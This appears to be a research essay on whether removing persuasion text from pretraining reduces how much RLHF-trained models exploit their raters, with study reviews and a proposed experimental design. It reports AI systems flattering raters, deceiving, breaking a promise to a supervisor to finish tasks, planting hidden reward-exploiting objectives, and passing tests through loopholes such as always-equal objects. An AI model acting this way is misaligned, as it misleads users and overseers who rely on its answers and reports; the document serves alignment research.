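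Differences in what was measured probably explain much of the gap between one novel and 305 million tokens, though the models and topics also differed. A model can pick up the vocabulary and manner of medical articles from a small sample without learning which drug treats which disease, and *Deep Ignorance* tested facts. If so, the effects of a persuasion filter may be easy to undo, because a flattering or confident manner seems closer to a style of writing than to a list of facts. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also raises some doubt about what slow relearning proves, arguing that it can partly reflect how a model's internal numbers happen to be arranged, as well as what the model knows.

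The filtered models could also use knowledge provided in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. When users reveal what they hope to hear, they unintentionally put such knowledge in the prompt, where a pretraining filter cannot remove it.

### Filtering for behaviour

Teams led by Maini and by Li found that models trained on less toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour after safety training. Both teams suspected that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. Because of these results, O'Brien and colleagues asked whether filtering works for behaviour as well as for facts.

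O'Brien and colleagues took two of Maini's models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, and tried to make them comply with harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and much easier to corrupt by putting examples of compliance in the prompt. They concluded that filtering may work for knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small share of documents, but may fail for what they call propensities, such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with bad requests, which don't require precise knowledge.

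This hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited. The biology and toxicity experiments also differed in model size, filter and testing method, so the type of target is not the only possible explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the wider literature, that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

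Unlearning tries to remove something from a finished model. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) argues that models represent dangerous knowledge and toxic language differently, so no single method suits both. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) points out that deception depends on the situation, because a model may tell the truth when nothing is at stake and say something else under pressure. Training the model to answer as if there were no pressure removed nearly all the deception, but the model also began to ignore the situation in other ways. Rater exploitation also depends on the situation, because the model is responding to a rater's weaknesses. A good assistant, however, also has to respond to the person it is talking to.

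The closest test of filtering pretraining data to change behaviour is *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers suspected that models misbehave partly because they are trained on so many stories and articles in which AI systems misbehave. They used keyword lists to remove discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of other non-human intelligent beings, which took out 9.3% of the pretraining data. They also trained two models on unfiltered data with about 1% artificial documents added. One model's documents showed AI systems choosing well in high-stakes decisions, and the other's showed them choosing badly.

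All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on at least 550 billion tokens. The researchers then gave them 4,174 short scenarios involving deception, sycophancy, seeking power and other misbehaviour, each with a good and a bad option for an AI assistant. The artificial documents were based on about two thirds of these scenarios.

| Training data | Bad choices, scenarios used for the documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
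|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The filter clearly changed the model's behavior. Ignorance alone cannot explain a rate of 31% or 22%, because a model that merely failed to understand the scenarios would choose at random and be wrong half the time. But the unfiltered model's 45% is not far from random either, which makes it a weak example of a badly behaved model. Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition because each run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end processor, so they could not check how much the results would vary by chance.

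Good examples worked far better than filtering, and combining the two worked about as well as good examples alone. Good examples also take less compute to use, because they can be added late. After further training, a model that received them only in the last 1% of its initial training made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for one that received them throughout. A filter can't be added late, because the model has already read the text by then. For rater exploitation, an obvious alternative to a persuasion filter would be to train on documents in which assistants give people accurate answers that they don't want to hear.

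The result may depend largely on the subject of the removed text. Tice and colleagues tell the model that it is an AI assistant and ask what it would do, so stories about AI are directly relevant to the answer. Persuasion text is mostly about people, and a model might be trained on many sales manuals without learning that AI assistants behave like salesmen. In that case, removing the manuals would do little to change the model's tendencies, though it might still make the model a less skilful persuader.

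### What later training does to these effects

Tice and colleagues also gave their models supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, with examples of safe behaviour in both stages. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still made bad choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. The model with bad examples had been the worst before this training, but afterwards it did better than the unfiltered model, with or without the instruction. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for later training to target. Timing seems to matter, since some models that received bad examples only late remained worse. The ranking of models straight after pretraining therefore does not reliably predict their ranking after later training.

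OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) repeated part of the experiment on a stronger model. Researchers trained a model the size of the company's o4-mini on 340 million tokens of either the good or the bad examples, then trained it to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. On the scenarios of Tice and colleagues, the models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On tests using realistic conversations, models trained on good and bad examples had similar results, both at least as good as those of a model trained on neither. On tests in which the models acted as agents, including coding problems they could pass only by cheating, results did not differ significantly on average. The experiment did not involve filtering, but it suggests that effects on multiple-choice scenarios may not carry over to how models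 behave in use.

Later training can also work against earlier training, as RLHF does when it rewards exploitation. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied such a conflict with models of up to 110 billion parameters. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning ships to trade routes, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The rate fell to 13% when just 164 of the fine-tuning examples clearly favoured profit. The model could still describe the charter and said it preferred following rules to making a profit.

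Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too, even without conflicting examples. In a different model, training on the charter raised the rate of following it by 34% with imitation fine-tuning, but by only 8% with reinforcement learning without written reasoning. These experiments added a motive, which later training may override more easily than it can restore missing knowledge. But if a persuasion filter works mainly by making a model less inclined to flatter, a few ratings that reward flattery could cancel it.

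### From biology to a social skill

The biology filters succeeded under favourable conditions. The facts were precise, so a model that half remembered them gave wrong answers, and they were concentrated in documents with an unusual vocabulary. Flattery is harder to filter because even a clumsy compliment can raise a rater's score, and compliments occur in almost every kind of writing. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, a model fooled a rater with invented economic statistics. It drew on a general idea of how economists write, which no persuasion filter would remove.

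Finding the text would also be harder. Keyword lists are good at removing specific facts, but abstract concepts need a trained classifier, as *Position* (2026) notes when discussing how censors could use such filters. Skladany argues that checking training data is much more straightforward than blocking every harmful output. This is plausible for his targets, because research on loss aversion or the endowment effect uses those terms, so a keyword list would find most of it. His argument is less plausible for a novel in which a swindler wins a widow's trust by asking about her garden.

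Token filtering doesn't solve this problem. "Warfarin" is a medical word wherever it appears, but "What a thoughtful question" contains only ordinary words and is often an ordinary thing to say. Even if a filter removed the swindler's lines, the widow's replies would still show that something he said had worked. Removing the whole scene would avoid this, but doing so throughout fiction, advertising, journalism and private correspondence might mean discarding far more than the 8–9% of documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed.

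A persuasion filter could therefore succeed by the standards of the biology experiments and still leave flattery as common as before. It would be more likely to help with techniques that take some study, such as choosing an opening offer in a negotiation, than with agreeing or sounding confident.

A model could also relearn persuasion differently from how it could relearn filtered knowledge of biological weapons. To restore knowledge of biological weapons, an attacker needs suitable text, and O'Brien and colleagues think getting it may be the main obstacle. The WMDP paper reports that its data and tests cost over $200,000, though they cover only fairly harmless material. RLHF could restore knowledge of persuasion without a collection of persuasive text, because the model writes its own attempts.

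## Which models have to be compared, and how?

A filtered model may exploit its raters less than an ordinary one because the filter worked, because the model is worse at everything, because it learned less from the feedback, or because it had a lucky training run. Telling these explanations apart requires at least four models, each measured before and after the same feedback training. Most parts of this design come from earlier experiments.

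### The four models

| Model | Pretraining data | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Everything | That feedback training causes no exploitation to begin with |
| Filtered | Persuasion text removed | That exploitation rises just as much without this text |
| Control | An equal amount of similar but harmless text removed | That losing any text of this amount and style has the same effect |
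| Restored | Filtered, then trained on the removed text | That the filtered model differs for some reason other than the missing text |

All four models need to be the same size and have the same amount of pretraining and the same later training. Text removed from the pretraining data therefore has to be replaced. Tice and colleagues repeated some of the remaining text, which brought their filtered model's 453.5 billion different tokens up to 500 billion. O'Brien and colleagues added science documents that their keyword list had flagged but their classifier had approved, which kept the share of science roughly constant. For persuasion, the equivalent would be to replace a manipulative advertisement with a plain one.

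*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) shows why it matters to include a control that removes the same number of conversations at random. The fine-tuning data had 1,000 conversations, and the researchers removed 244 that they expected to cause misbehaviour. They first compared this with removing half the conversations at random, which could not separate the effect of which conversations they removed from the effect of how many. They therefore added a version with 244 random conversations removed. With GPT-4.1, random removal led to less misbehaviour than targeted removal, and a second targeted selection also did worse than random removal. Comparing only filtered and unfiltered models could not have shown this. There was very little misbehaviour to remove in this data, so the result is not strong evidence against filtering.

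Removing random documents is a weak control, because a persuasion filter would remove a great deal of advertising, dialogue and fiction. A better control would remove documents of the same genre, length and quality that contain no persuasion. This matters most if the filter is imprecise. Glarou and Jaggi set their filter to catch 99% of medical documents, and more than half of what it removed was not medical. A persuasion filter set that way could leave a model with too little ordinary conversation to learn from, which might make it worse at pleasing people for reasons that have little to do with manipulation.

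The restored model is the filtered model trained further on the removed text, which is mixed with ordinary text so that the model does not forget other things. If its exploitation returns to the unfiltered level after feedback training, removing the text probably caused the filtered model's lower exploitation. Any extra training could change the model, so a copy of the filtered model should be trained on the same amount of text, all of it ordinary. The restored model might also exploit raters more than the unfiltered one, because text has a stronger effect when it comes late and concentrated, as Tice and colleagues found with their artificial documents before later training.

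All the models should get identical feedback training, and it should use reinforcement learning rather than DPO so that they can discover tricks by trial and error. They should also share one reward model that isn't built from any of them. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, and one built from the filtered model might reward different answers. That effect is worth studying separately, since a company that adopted filtering might well build both its reward model and the model it trains from the same filtered base.

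### The difference in differences

The main result is the rise in exploitation in the unfiltered model minus the rise in the filtered one. If *U* and *F* are the false approval rates of the unfiltered and filtered models, the difference in differences is

(*U* after − *U* before) − (*F* after − *F* before).

Here is an invented example:

| Model | False approval before | False approval after | Rise |
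|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 65% | 20 points |
| Filtered | 44% | 56% | 12 points |

The effect is 20 − 12 = 8 points, so the filter prevented two fifths of the rise. The final rates differ by 9 points, but they already differed by 1 point before feedback training. The control model shows how much of the effect is specific to persuasion. If its false approval rate rose by 17 points, removing similar harmless text would account for 3 of the 8 points, leaving 5 for the persuasion text.

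The difference in differences can mislead when the models start at very different rates. In the earlier flattery example with *k* = 1,000, it is more than 13 points in the wrong direction, only because the filtered model started lower. Researchers should also report the final rates and the change in the odds. In the table above, feedback training multiplies the odds of false approval by 2.27 in the unfiltered model and by 1.62 in the filtered one, so all three measures favour the filter.

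### How many judgements it takes

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The sample-size formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives for comparing two models extends easily to four rates. If each judgement is independent, the number needed for each model at each stage is

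*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the four rates] / *δ*²,

where *p* is a false approval rate and *δ* is the effect to detect. With rates near one half, each *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.25 and the sum is about 1. An 8-point effect then needs 7.84 / 0.08² = 1,225 judgements of wrong outputs per model and stage, or 4,900 for the filtered and unfiltered models together. A 5-point effect needs about 3,140 per model and stage, or more than 12,500 in all.

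These sample sizes are larger than people might expect because all four rates contribute noise. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can calculate the sample size for comparing two rates, but for an 8-point gap it gives only about 610 per group, half of what a difference in differences needs. Wen and colleagues chose 250 questions per task, and the model got about 100 of them wrong both before and after RLHF. That was enough to detect a rise of 24 points. With 100 judgements per model and stage, a difference in differences would have a margin of error of about ±20 points.

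Judgements are rarely independent, which further increases the number needed. For example, questions about the same passage tend to be easy or hard together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, which would take nine times as much data to offset. On another reading test the increase was only 10%, so researchers need a pilot study to estimate the increase in their own data.

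Raters create the same problem, because some are more trusting than others. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values of language models, gives the standard correction, which is to multiply the sample size by 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of judgements per rater and *ρ* is the correlation between two judgements by the same rater. Suppose a study would need 1,225 judgements of one model if they were all independent, and plans to have 35 raters judge 35 outputs each. Even a correlation of 0.05 multiplies the number needed by 2.7, to about 3,300.

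Much of this loss is avoidable if every rater judges the same number of outputs from each model, before and after training. A trusting rater then raises all the rates by similar amounts, so subtracting one rate from another removes most of the effect. Using the same questions for every model helps for the same reason. The study still needs many raters. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for standard corrections of this kind, and with 11 to 20 groups a nominal 5% risk of a false alarm becomes 8–12%. With Wen and colleagues' ten programmers, the rise in errors after RLHF only just reached significance (*p* = 0.049).

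More raters cannot make up for too few training runs. Suppose the rise in false approval varies between repeated training runs of the same model with a standard deviation of 4 points. With one run each, the gap between two identically trained models would have a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so an 8-point effect could easily be luck. With eight runs each, the standard deviation of the gap falls to 2 points. Nobody knows how much rater exploitation really varies between runs. Tice and colleagues' error bars reflect different wordings of the questions, not different training runs. They cite research suggesting that training is fairly stable between runs, but the varied timing of reward hacking in *SimHack* suggests that reinforcement learning may be less stable.

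### How far to train each model

The simplest rule is to give every model the same number of training steps, as a developer would. But a filtered model might learn more slowly from any reward. It would then have changed less after the same number of steps, and might exploit raters less for that reason alone.

Researchers usually use KL divergence to measure how far a model has moved from its starting point. They sample answers from the trained model, take the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, and average the results. Gao and colleagues (2022) used this measure to study overoptimisation, in which the training reward keeps rising but real quality stalls or falls. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. Its scores first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off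 or declined.

Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the turning point depends on the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. If *K* is the KL divergence and *M* the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, the possible gain in real quality is roughly

*σ* √(2 × the smaller of *K* and log(*pM*)),

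where *σ* is how much the quality of answers varies and *p* is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Moving further from the starting model helps until *K* reaches about log(*pM*). Beyond that the comparisons have nothing more to teach, and more optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Because of the logarithm, the limit moves slowly. With *p* = 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises it only from 9.2 to 13.8. The rule fitted their experiments well, with up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, although they selected among answers from a fixed model rather than training one by reinforcement learning.

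A filtering experiment should train the models past the point where real quality peaks, because exploitation is most likely there. Researchers should also save versions of each model from early in training, because overoptimisation can begin before a model has gone through its training data once, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). The survey also reports that overoptimisation is similar across training methods and model sizes.

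With these saved versions, researchers can compare models at the same KL divergence or the same training reward. Both comparisons are useful but biased. At equal KL divergence, the filtered model will tend to flatter less almost by definition, because a model that starts with less flattery must diverge further to reach the same rate. To flatter in 71% of answers, a model that starts at 20% needs a divergence of at least 0.6, but one that starts at 2% needs at least 2.2. Equal divergence also does not guarantee equal optimisation pressure. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), similar divergences accompanied severe overoptimisation in a 2.8-billion-parameter model but no immediate collapse in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

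Comparing the models at equal training reward is biased against the filter. If the unfiltered model earns much of its reward through exploits, a filtered model that lacks them may never reach the same reward. Researchers would then have to compare it with an early version of the unfiltered model, from before it learned most of its exploits.

The main comparison should probably be between models trained for the same number of steps, with false approval also plotted against KL divergence and training reward. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) has a similar plot. It varied the penalty for moving away from the starting model and plotted reward against divergence for two training methods, with almost the same results for both. If a filtered model still has lower false approval at equal reward, that is strong evidence for the filter. If its advantage disappears at equal divergence, the filter probably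 only slowed training down.

### Raters and questions

Testing four models before and after training gives eight versions, which should all answer the same questions. Each rater should see only one version's answer to any question, because someone who has already looked into a question is harder to fool. Raters should not know which version wrote an answer. They also need to see plenty of correct answers, or they may notice that everything is wrong and start rejecting every answer.

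The wrong answers must be equally hard to check. Wen and colleagues used only questions that every version got wrong, but this is harder with two models at two stages, which makes four versions. If each version were wrong half the time and their errors were unrelated, only one question in sixteen would qualify. Real errors overlap much more, but the remaining questions would still be unusually hard. Researchers could instead estimate each question's difficulty with other models or people and compare wrong answers to questions of similar difficulty. They could also tell each model to defend an assigned wrong answer. Every question would then be usable, but the test would measure how well a model can mislead on request rather than how often it misleads without being asked.

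False approval also doesn't measure how often a model is wrong. Suppose the unfiltered model is wrong on 30% of questions and raters accept 65% of those wrong answers, while the filtered model is wrong on 40% and raters accept 56%. Raters would then accept a wrong answer on 19.5% of all questions with the unfiltered model and 22.4% with the filtered one, so the filtered model's users would accept more errors even though each error is less convincing.

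The final measurement needs human raters, at least for the filtered, unfiltered and control models. Training pushes a model towards cases where a simulated rater is wrong, and people may not share those errors. This can happen even when the simulated rater agrees well with people on average. The two-test reward that Wen and colleagues used for programming had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one person and another. Simulated raters are much cheaper than people, and they are suitable for the training itself, for choosing tasks and for estimating how much results vary between runs. An AI judge used as an additional check should not be the reward model that trained the models.

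The researchers should preregister the study by publishing their plan before they collect the results. Otherwise, they could choose among many comparisons after seeing the data. Testing five kinds of exploitation at equal steps, equal divergence and equal reward would give them 15 chances of a false alarm. If the tests were independent and used the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 54%. *evalci* can correct for this across all the comparisons, including any that a researcher might prefer not to report.

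The plan should name one main outcome, the questions, when training stops, the rules for excluding raters and the smallest effect that would matter. It should also define approval. Wen and colleagues counted a verdict as approval only if the rater was more than 50% confident that the answer was correct, so "not sure" counted as rejection. They also began the human study with a different set of questions and reweighted the results later. The change may have been reasonable, but a published plan would let readers check whether such choices affected the result.

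### What it would cost

Pretraining the unfiltered, filtered and control models would take 60,000 H100 processor-hours if each run took 20,000, as it did for Tice and colleagues. If the filter removed 9% of the data, training the restored model on that text would add about 1,800 processor-hours. A cluster of 128 H100s, the size that O'Brien and colleagues used, could finish all this training in about three weeks. O'Brien and colleagues' contract for all their pretraining runs, which produced at least four models, came to $476,000.

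Filtering also takes time. O'Brien and colleagues needed about a day and a half on 80 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours. A persuasion filter without a useful keyword list would take longer, because the classifier would have to check every document.

Feedback training takes much less compute than pretraining. Each run in Chandna and colleagues' ICLR Blogposts replication took 576 processor hours. At that rate, five repeats for each of the four models would take about 11,500 hours, less than a single pretraining run. These repeats would show how much the results depend on chance in feedback training, but not how much they depend on chance in pretraining.

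Detecting an 8-point effect across the eight versions would take 9,800 judgements of wrong answers, plus about as many of correct ones so that raters can't assume every answer is wrong. At three minutes per judgement, that is 980 hours, compared with 150 for the whole study by Wen and colleagues. At $3 per judgement, their top rate on the reading task, it would cost about $59,000, and more if the judgements are not independent, because more of them would be needed.

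Reusing published models can reduce the number of training runs a study needs. Tice and colleagues avoided a full run by using the unfiltered model from O'Brien and colleagues as their baseline. A persuasion study could do the same if it closely copied the rest of that model's training recipe. It could also give identical feedback training to the published unfiltered and biology-filtered models. Removing biology should hardly affect flattery, so any difference in flattery between the two would show how large an effect can arise from chance or from filtering in general.

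### Cheaper experiments

Small models would save money. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens takes about 190 times less computation than one of the large runs, judging by parameters multiplied by training tokens. But small models may be too weak to exploit anyone. Rathi and Radford found that below 1.8 billion parameters, even their unfiltered models did too poorly on medical exams to show whether filtering had worked. A small model might likewise be unable to write a wrong argument that convinces anyone, so the filter would have nothing to prevent. Small models are more useful for testing the procedure and for estimating how much results vary between pretraining runs, which would be too expensive to measure with large ones.

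Another option is to filter only the midtraining data. O'Brien and colleagues published their unfiltered model as it stood after 500 billion tokens, and training it on another 50 billion would take about 1,800 hours. But if filtering the midtraining data made no difference, filtering from the start might still work. It may be more informative to add persuasion text during midtraining and see whether feedback training then leads to more exploitation. A clear increase would show that such text matters, though not that removing it would help. No increase could mean that the text does not matter, or that the model had already learned enough about persuasion.

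Researchers could also make a finished model unlearn persuasion. One method, RMU, trains the model so that text on the target subject produces random internal activity while other text produces the usual activity. This is fast, but further training easily undoes it. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring medical ability took 13 times as much text after the stronger form of token filtering as after RMU, and 1.5 times as much after document filtering. Feedback training might restore persuasion in the same way, so if unlearning failed to reduce exploitation, that would not show that filtering fails too. A smaller rise in exploitation would be encouraging, unless a copy that had unlearned an unrelated subject showed the same reduction.

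## What can planted reward biases show?

Counting how often real raters accept wrong answers takes thousands of judgements, and the count alone doesn't show which of their weaknesses a model has exploited. Researchers can avoid both problems by planting a bias, which means deliberately building a known error into the reward. For example, they could add a bonus for every recipe that contains chocolate. They would know the size of the bonus, a simple program could count the recipes with chocolate, and nobody would have to be misled. A planted bias can't show how people would respond, but it is easy enough to test many times. It also allows a more specific test of the filtering hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, a model without persuasion knowledge should learn flattery more slowly than an unfiltered model, but learn to add chocolate just as quickly.

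### Teaching a model which errors to exploit

The most elaborate set of planted biases comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, wanted a model with a secret aim so they could practise uncovering it. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. Most are arbitrary, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, for needless decimals ("August has 31.0 days") or for giving the population of every country mentioned. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 522,670 news stories, memos, abstracts and other documents that a language model had written about a fictional Oxford study that discovered these errors. On multiple-choice questions about the documents, the probability Haiku gave to the right answer rose from 42% to 90%.

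The researchers later trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases. The model first imitated answers that exploited them, then reinforcement learning rewarded it for each one it used. The researchers held out the other five biases and tried to remove every imitation example in which any of the five could have come up. They measured exploitation as the share of answers that showed a bias, among those that could have shown it.

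| Stage | Rewarded biases | Held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After imitation | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The rates start above zero because some recipes ought to contain chocolate. The rise in the right-hand column suggests that the model learned the particular behaviours that earned reward and also a general habit of doing things it had read that reward models rate highly. An average over five biases depends a good deal on which five are chosen, but two other choices of held-out biases gave similar results.

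The researchers gave the same later training to a model that had never seen the documents. Its exploitation of the held-out biases ended at only 20%, and it learned even the rewarded biases less well. When they skipped imitation and used reinforcement learning alone, exploitation still spread to the held-out biases in a model trained on the documents, while a model not trained on them learned poorly overall.

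### The replication

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained the larger Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents and used DPO instead of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, they sampled six answers, four of them with an instruction to maximise the reward model's score. They paired the two answers that exploited the most biases with the two that exploited the fewest. Training on these pairs raised exploitation of both the rewarded and the held-out biases. Plain fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers raised exploitation of the rewarded biases but lowered exploitation of the held-out ones.

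In the original study, exploitation also spread during imitation, from 20% to 34%, so the results don't show that only preference training spreads it. Faulty data cleaning may explain why the studies disagree. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that they failed to remove some examples in which a held-out bias could have come up but didn't. Plain fine-tuning on these examples would teach the model to avoid the bias, but DPO would not, because it learns from the difference between two answers, and neither answer in such a pair shows the bias. Marks and colleagues found that a few examples in their own data did show held-out biases, which could have inflated their result. But exploitation also spread in their version without imitation, so it didn't depend on these examples.

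### How far the inference runs backwards

These experiments did the reverse of filtering by adding knowledge about the evaluator, and exploitation rose. The model that never saw the documents is closest to a filtered one. It had the same later training but exploited the reward less, as the filtering hypothesis predicts.

The comparison makes filtering look more effective than it is likely to be against flattery. The biases were fictional, so leaving out the documents left the model with no other source of information about them. No filter could make a model as ignorant of flattery. The biases are also arbitrary, so a model is unlikely to find them by chance. It might write thousands of answers without once putting an element's atomic number in brackets, but it will produce a compliment fairly soon. Removing knowledge should matter less when the exploit is something the model does anyway.

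The documents also differ in content from persuasion text. They described what reward models reward, whereas a sales manual describes what customers fall for, and the model has to infer that a rater resembles a customer. The result is therefore better evidence for removing text about reward models and their faults than for removing text about persuasion. Reinforcement learning also lasted only 75 to 100 steps, because answers became incoherent with more training, so the study can't show whether a model that hasn't learned an exploit never will or just needs more time.

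Another test shows how information might get around a filter. Marks and colleagues put a news article about a new reward-model bias into the prompt, then asked about something unrelated. After the full training, the model adopted the bias more often when the article attributed it to reward models than when it attributed it to, for example, mathematicians. The model that had never seen the documents also developed some of this tendency. The effect was small and uncertain in the Llama replication.

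### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) use invented documents to measure how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and another copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If each copy then uses the marks its own grader supposedly prefers, the model puts the grader's preferences ahead of the users'.

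The documents have to present the two parties as disagreeing because a model may otherwise assume that they agree. In an early trial, the researchers took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that European law required a certain coding style. It adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership would want to obey the law.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a single run of reinforcement learning without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks, and 24% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Believing that the grader rewarded finished tasks rather than honesty therefore multiplied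 the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 in the early version and 68 in the late one. In a separate test of coding style, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the model it came from.

Planted reward biases are useful for a filtering study because some of them, such as a preference for one kind of quotation mark, can be exploited without any knowledge of persuasion. A filtered model might exploit raters less because it doesn't know what sways them, or because it has become less inclined to chase reward of any kind. If the filtered and unfiltered models follow the grader's preference in quotation marks equally closely, the filter probably hasn't changed that general inclination. Researchers could then teach copies of both models that the grader rewards compliments and users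 dislike them, or the reverse. If the filtered model began to flatter as readily as the unfiltered one, it would still have the ability to flatter and would have lacked only the information that flattery is rewarded.

But a finding of no difference would be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap may only mean that the model did not adopt the new belief.

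### Planting a phrase or a keyword

Researchers can also plant a bias directly in the human preference data, or in a substitute for it, without documents about the bias. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred answer in 80% of their training pairs and to the start of the rejected answer in the other 20%. When they trained Llama 3 8B against an ordinary reward model built from these pairs, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of test prompts. Two reward models designed to ignore such accidental associations reduced this share to 62.64% and 19.78%.

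The experiment shows that the choice of reward model matters, but it doesn't show how quickly a model learns to agree. The model had already learned the phrase by imitating the preferred answers, before any reinforcement learning. The users in the training prompts were also right, so agreeing with them was accurate. For a filtering test, researchers would have to keep the planted feature out of the imitation data and measure how common it is before feedback training starts.

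A feature can spread even if the rater doesn't favor it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a model whose answers tended to be better when they contained the word "AI". Between otherwise similar answers, the judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the one without the word 79.4% of the time. But it also preferred better answers, and the reward model trained on its choices did not separate quality from the keyword. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers with the word from 19% to 100%. When the researchers made answers with and without the word equally good, selecting the highest-scoring answers no longer made the word more common.

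They also used the same preference data to train two models in which the word had no connection with quality. The word's share rose from 10% to 21.4% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. This kind of amplification requires no knowledge of persuasion, and it could easily confound the results of a filtering study. If a model's better answers also sound more confident, RLHF may make confidence more common even if it sways no rater. A persuasion filter might weaken the link between confidence and quality by removing polished prose. It would then appear to reduce exploitation when it had only changed which features occur together.

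### Finding exploits by trial and error

None of this shows how quickly a model finds an exploit that nobody has described to it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) studied this with programming problems and an incomplete set of tests that had three loopholes. One let a program pass the tests by returning an object that counts as equal to whatever it is compared with. The models saw the problems but no description of the tests or their loopholes.

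In the main run, the share of solutions that passed a complete set of tests peaked at 49% around step 100, then fell to 12% as the share of exploits approached 65%. The researchers periodically asked the model about a fixed set of solutions, including whether the faulty tests would accept them and why. The model's ability to explain the exploits improved before exploitation became common. Feedback training had therefore taught it about its evaluator, which is discouraging for any filter that removes such knowledge beforehand. When the researchers closed some of the loopholes, the model exploited the remaining ones.

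These were coding models, though, and already knew how Python compares objects, so they only had to discover that the trick earned reward. A model filtered for persuasion would be in a similar position if it had learned from ordinary conversation how to write a compliment. It would find it harder to discover an exploit that required a technique it had never seen.

### A test with two families of bias

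The design proposed below combines parts of these experiments. It plants two families of biases and compares how quickly the filtered and unfiltered models learn to exploit each family.

The persuasion family contains weaknesses that books on persuasion describe. The reward could favour answers that compliment the user, cite an irrelevant or invented expert, or express certainty where the evidence is weak. The arbitrary family could borrow chocolate, needless decimals and national populations from Marks and colleagues. Their list needs some sorting, because a few of its biases are close to flattery, such as telling the user how enjoyable their text was to read. In every case the reward would be

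*r* = *q* + *bx*,

where *q* is a score for the quality of the answer, *x* is 1 if the answer has the planted feature and 0 if not, and *b* is the bonus. The bonus should exceed the loss of quality by about the same amount for every feature. Chocolate ruins sushi, while a compliment costs almost nothing, so equal bonuses would make flattery easier to learn.

Researchers would compare how many training steps each model takes to start exploiting the planted bias. They would test each model every few steps on new prompts where the feature is possible but unhelpful, and record when its rate first reaches, say, 50% and stays there for three tests in a row. Runs that never reach that threshold must stay in the analysis as "longer than the whole run", because excluding them would discard the cases where the filter worked best.

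The features in the two families must be about equally common in the unfiltered model before training, because the starting rate has a large effect on speed. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each step raises the log-odds of a feature, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), in proportion to *bp*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its current share of answers. If the feature is rare, few answers have it and the model gets little evidence that it pays. Adding up the steps, the time needed to go from *p* to 50% is proportional to

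(1 − *p*)/*p* − *p*/(1 − *p*) + 2 ln((1 − *p*)/*p*).

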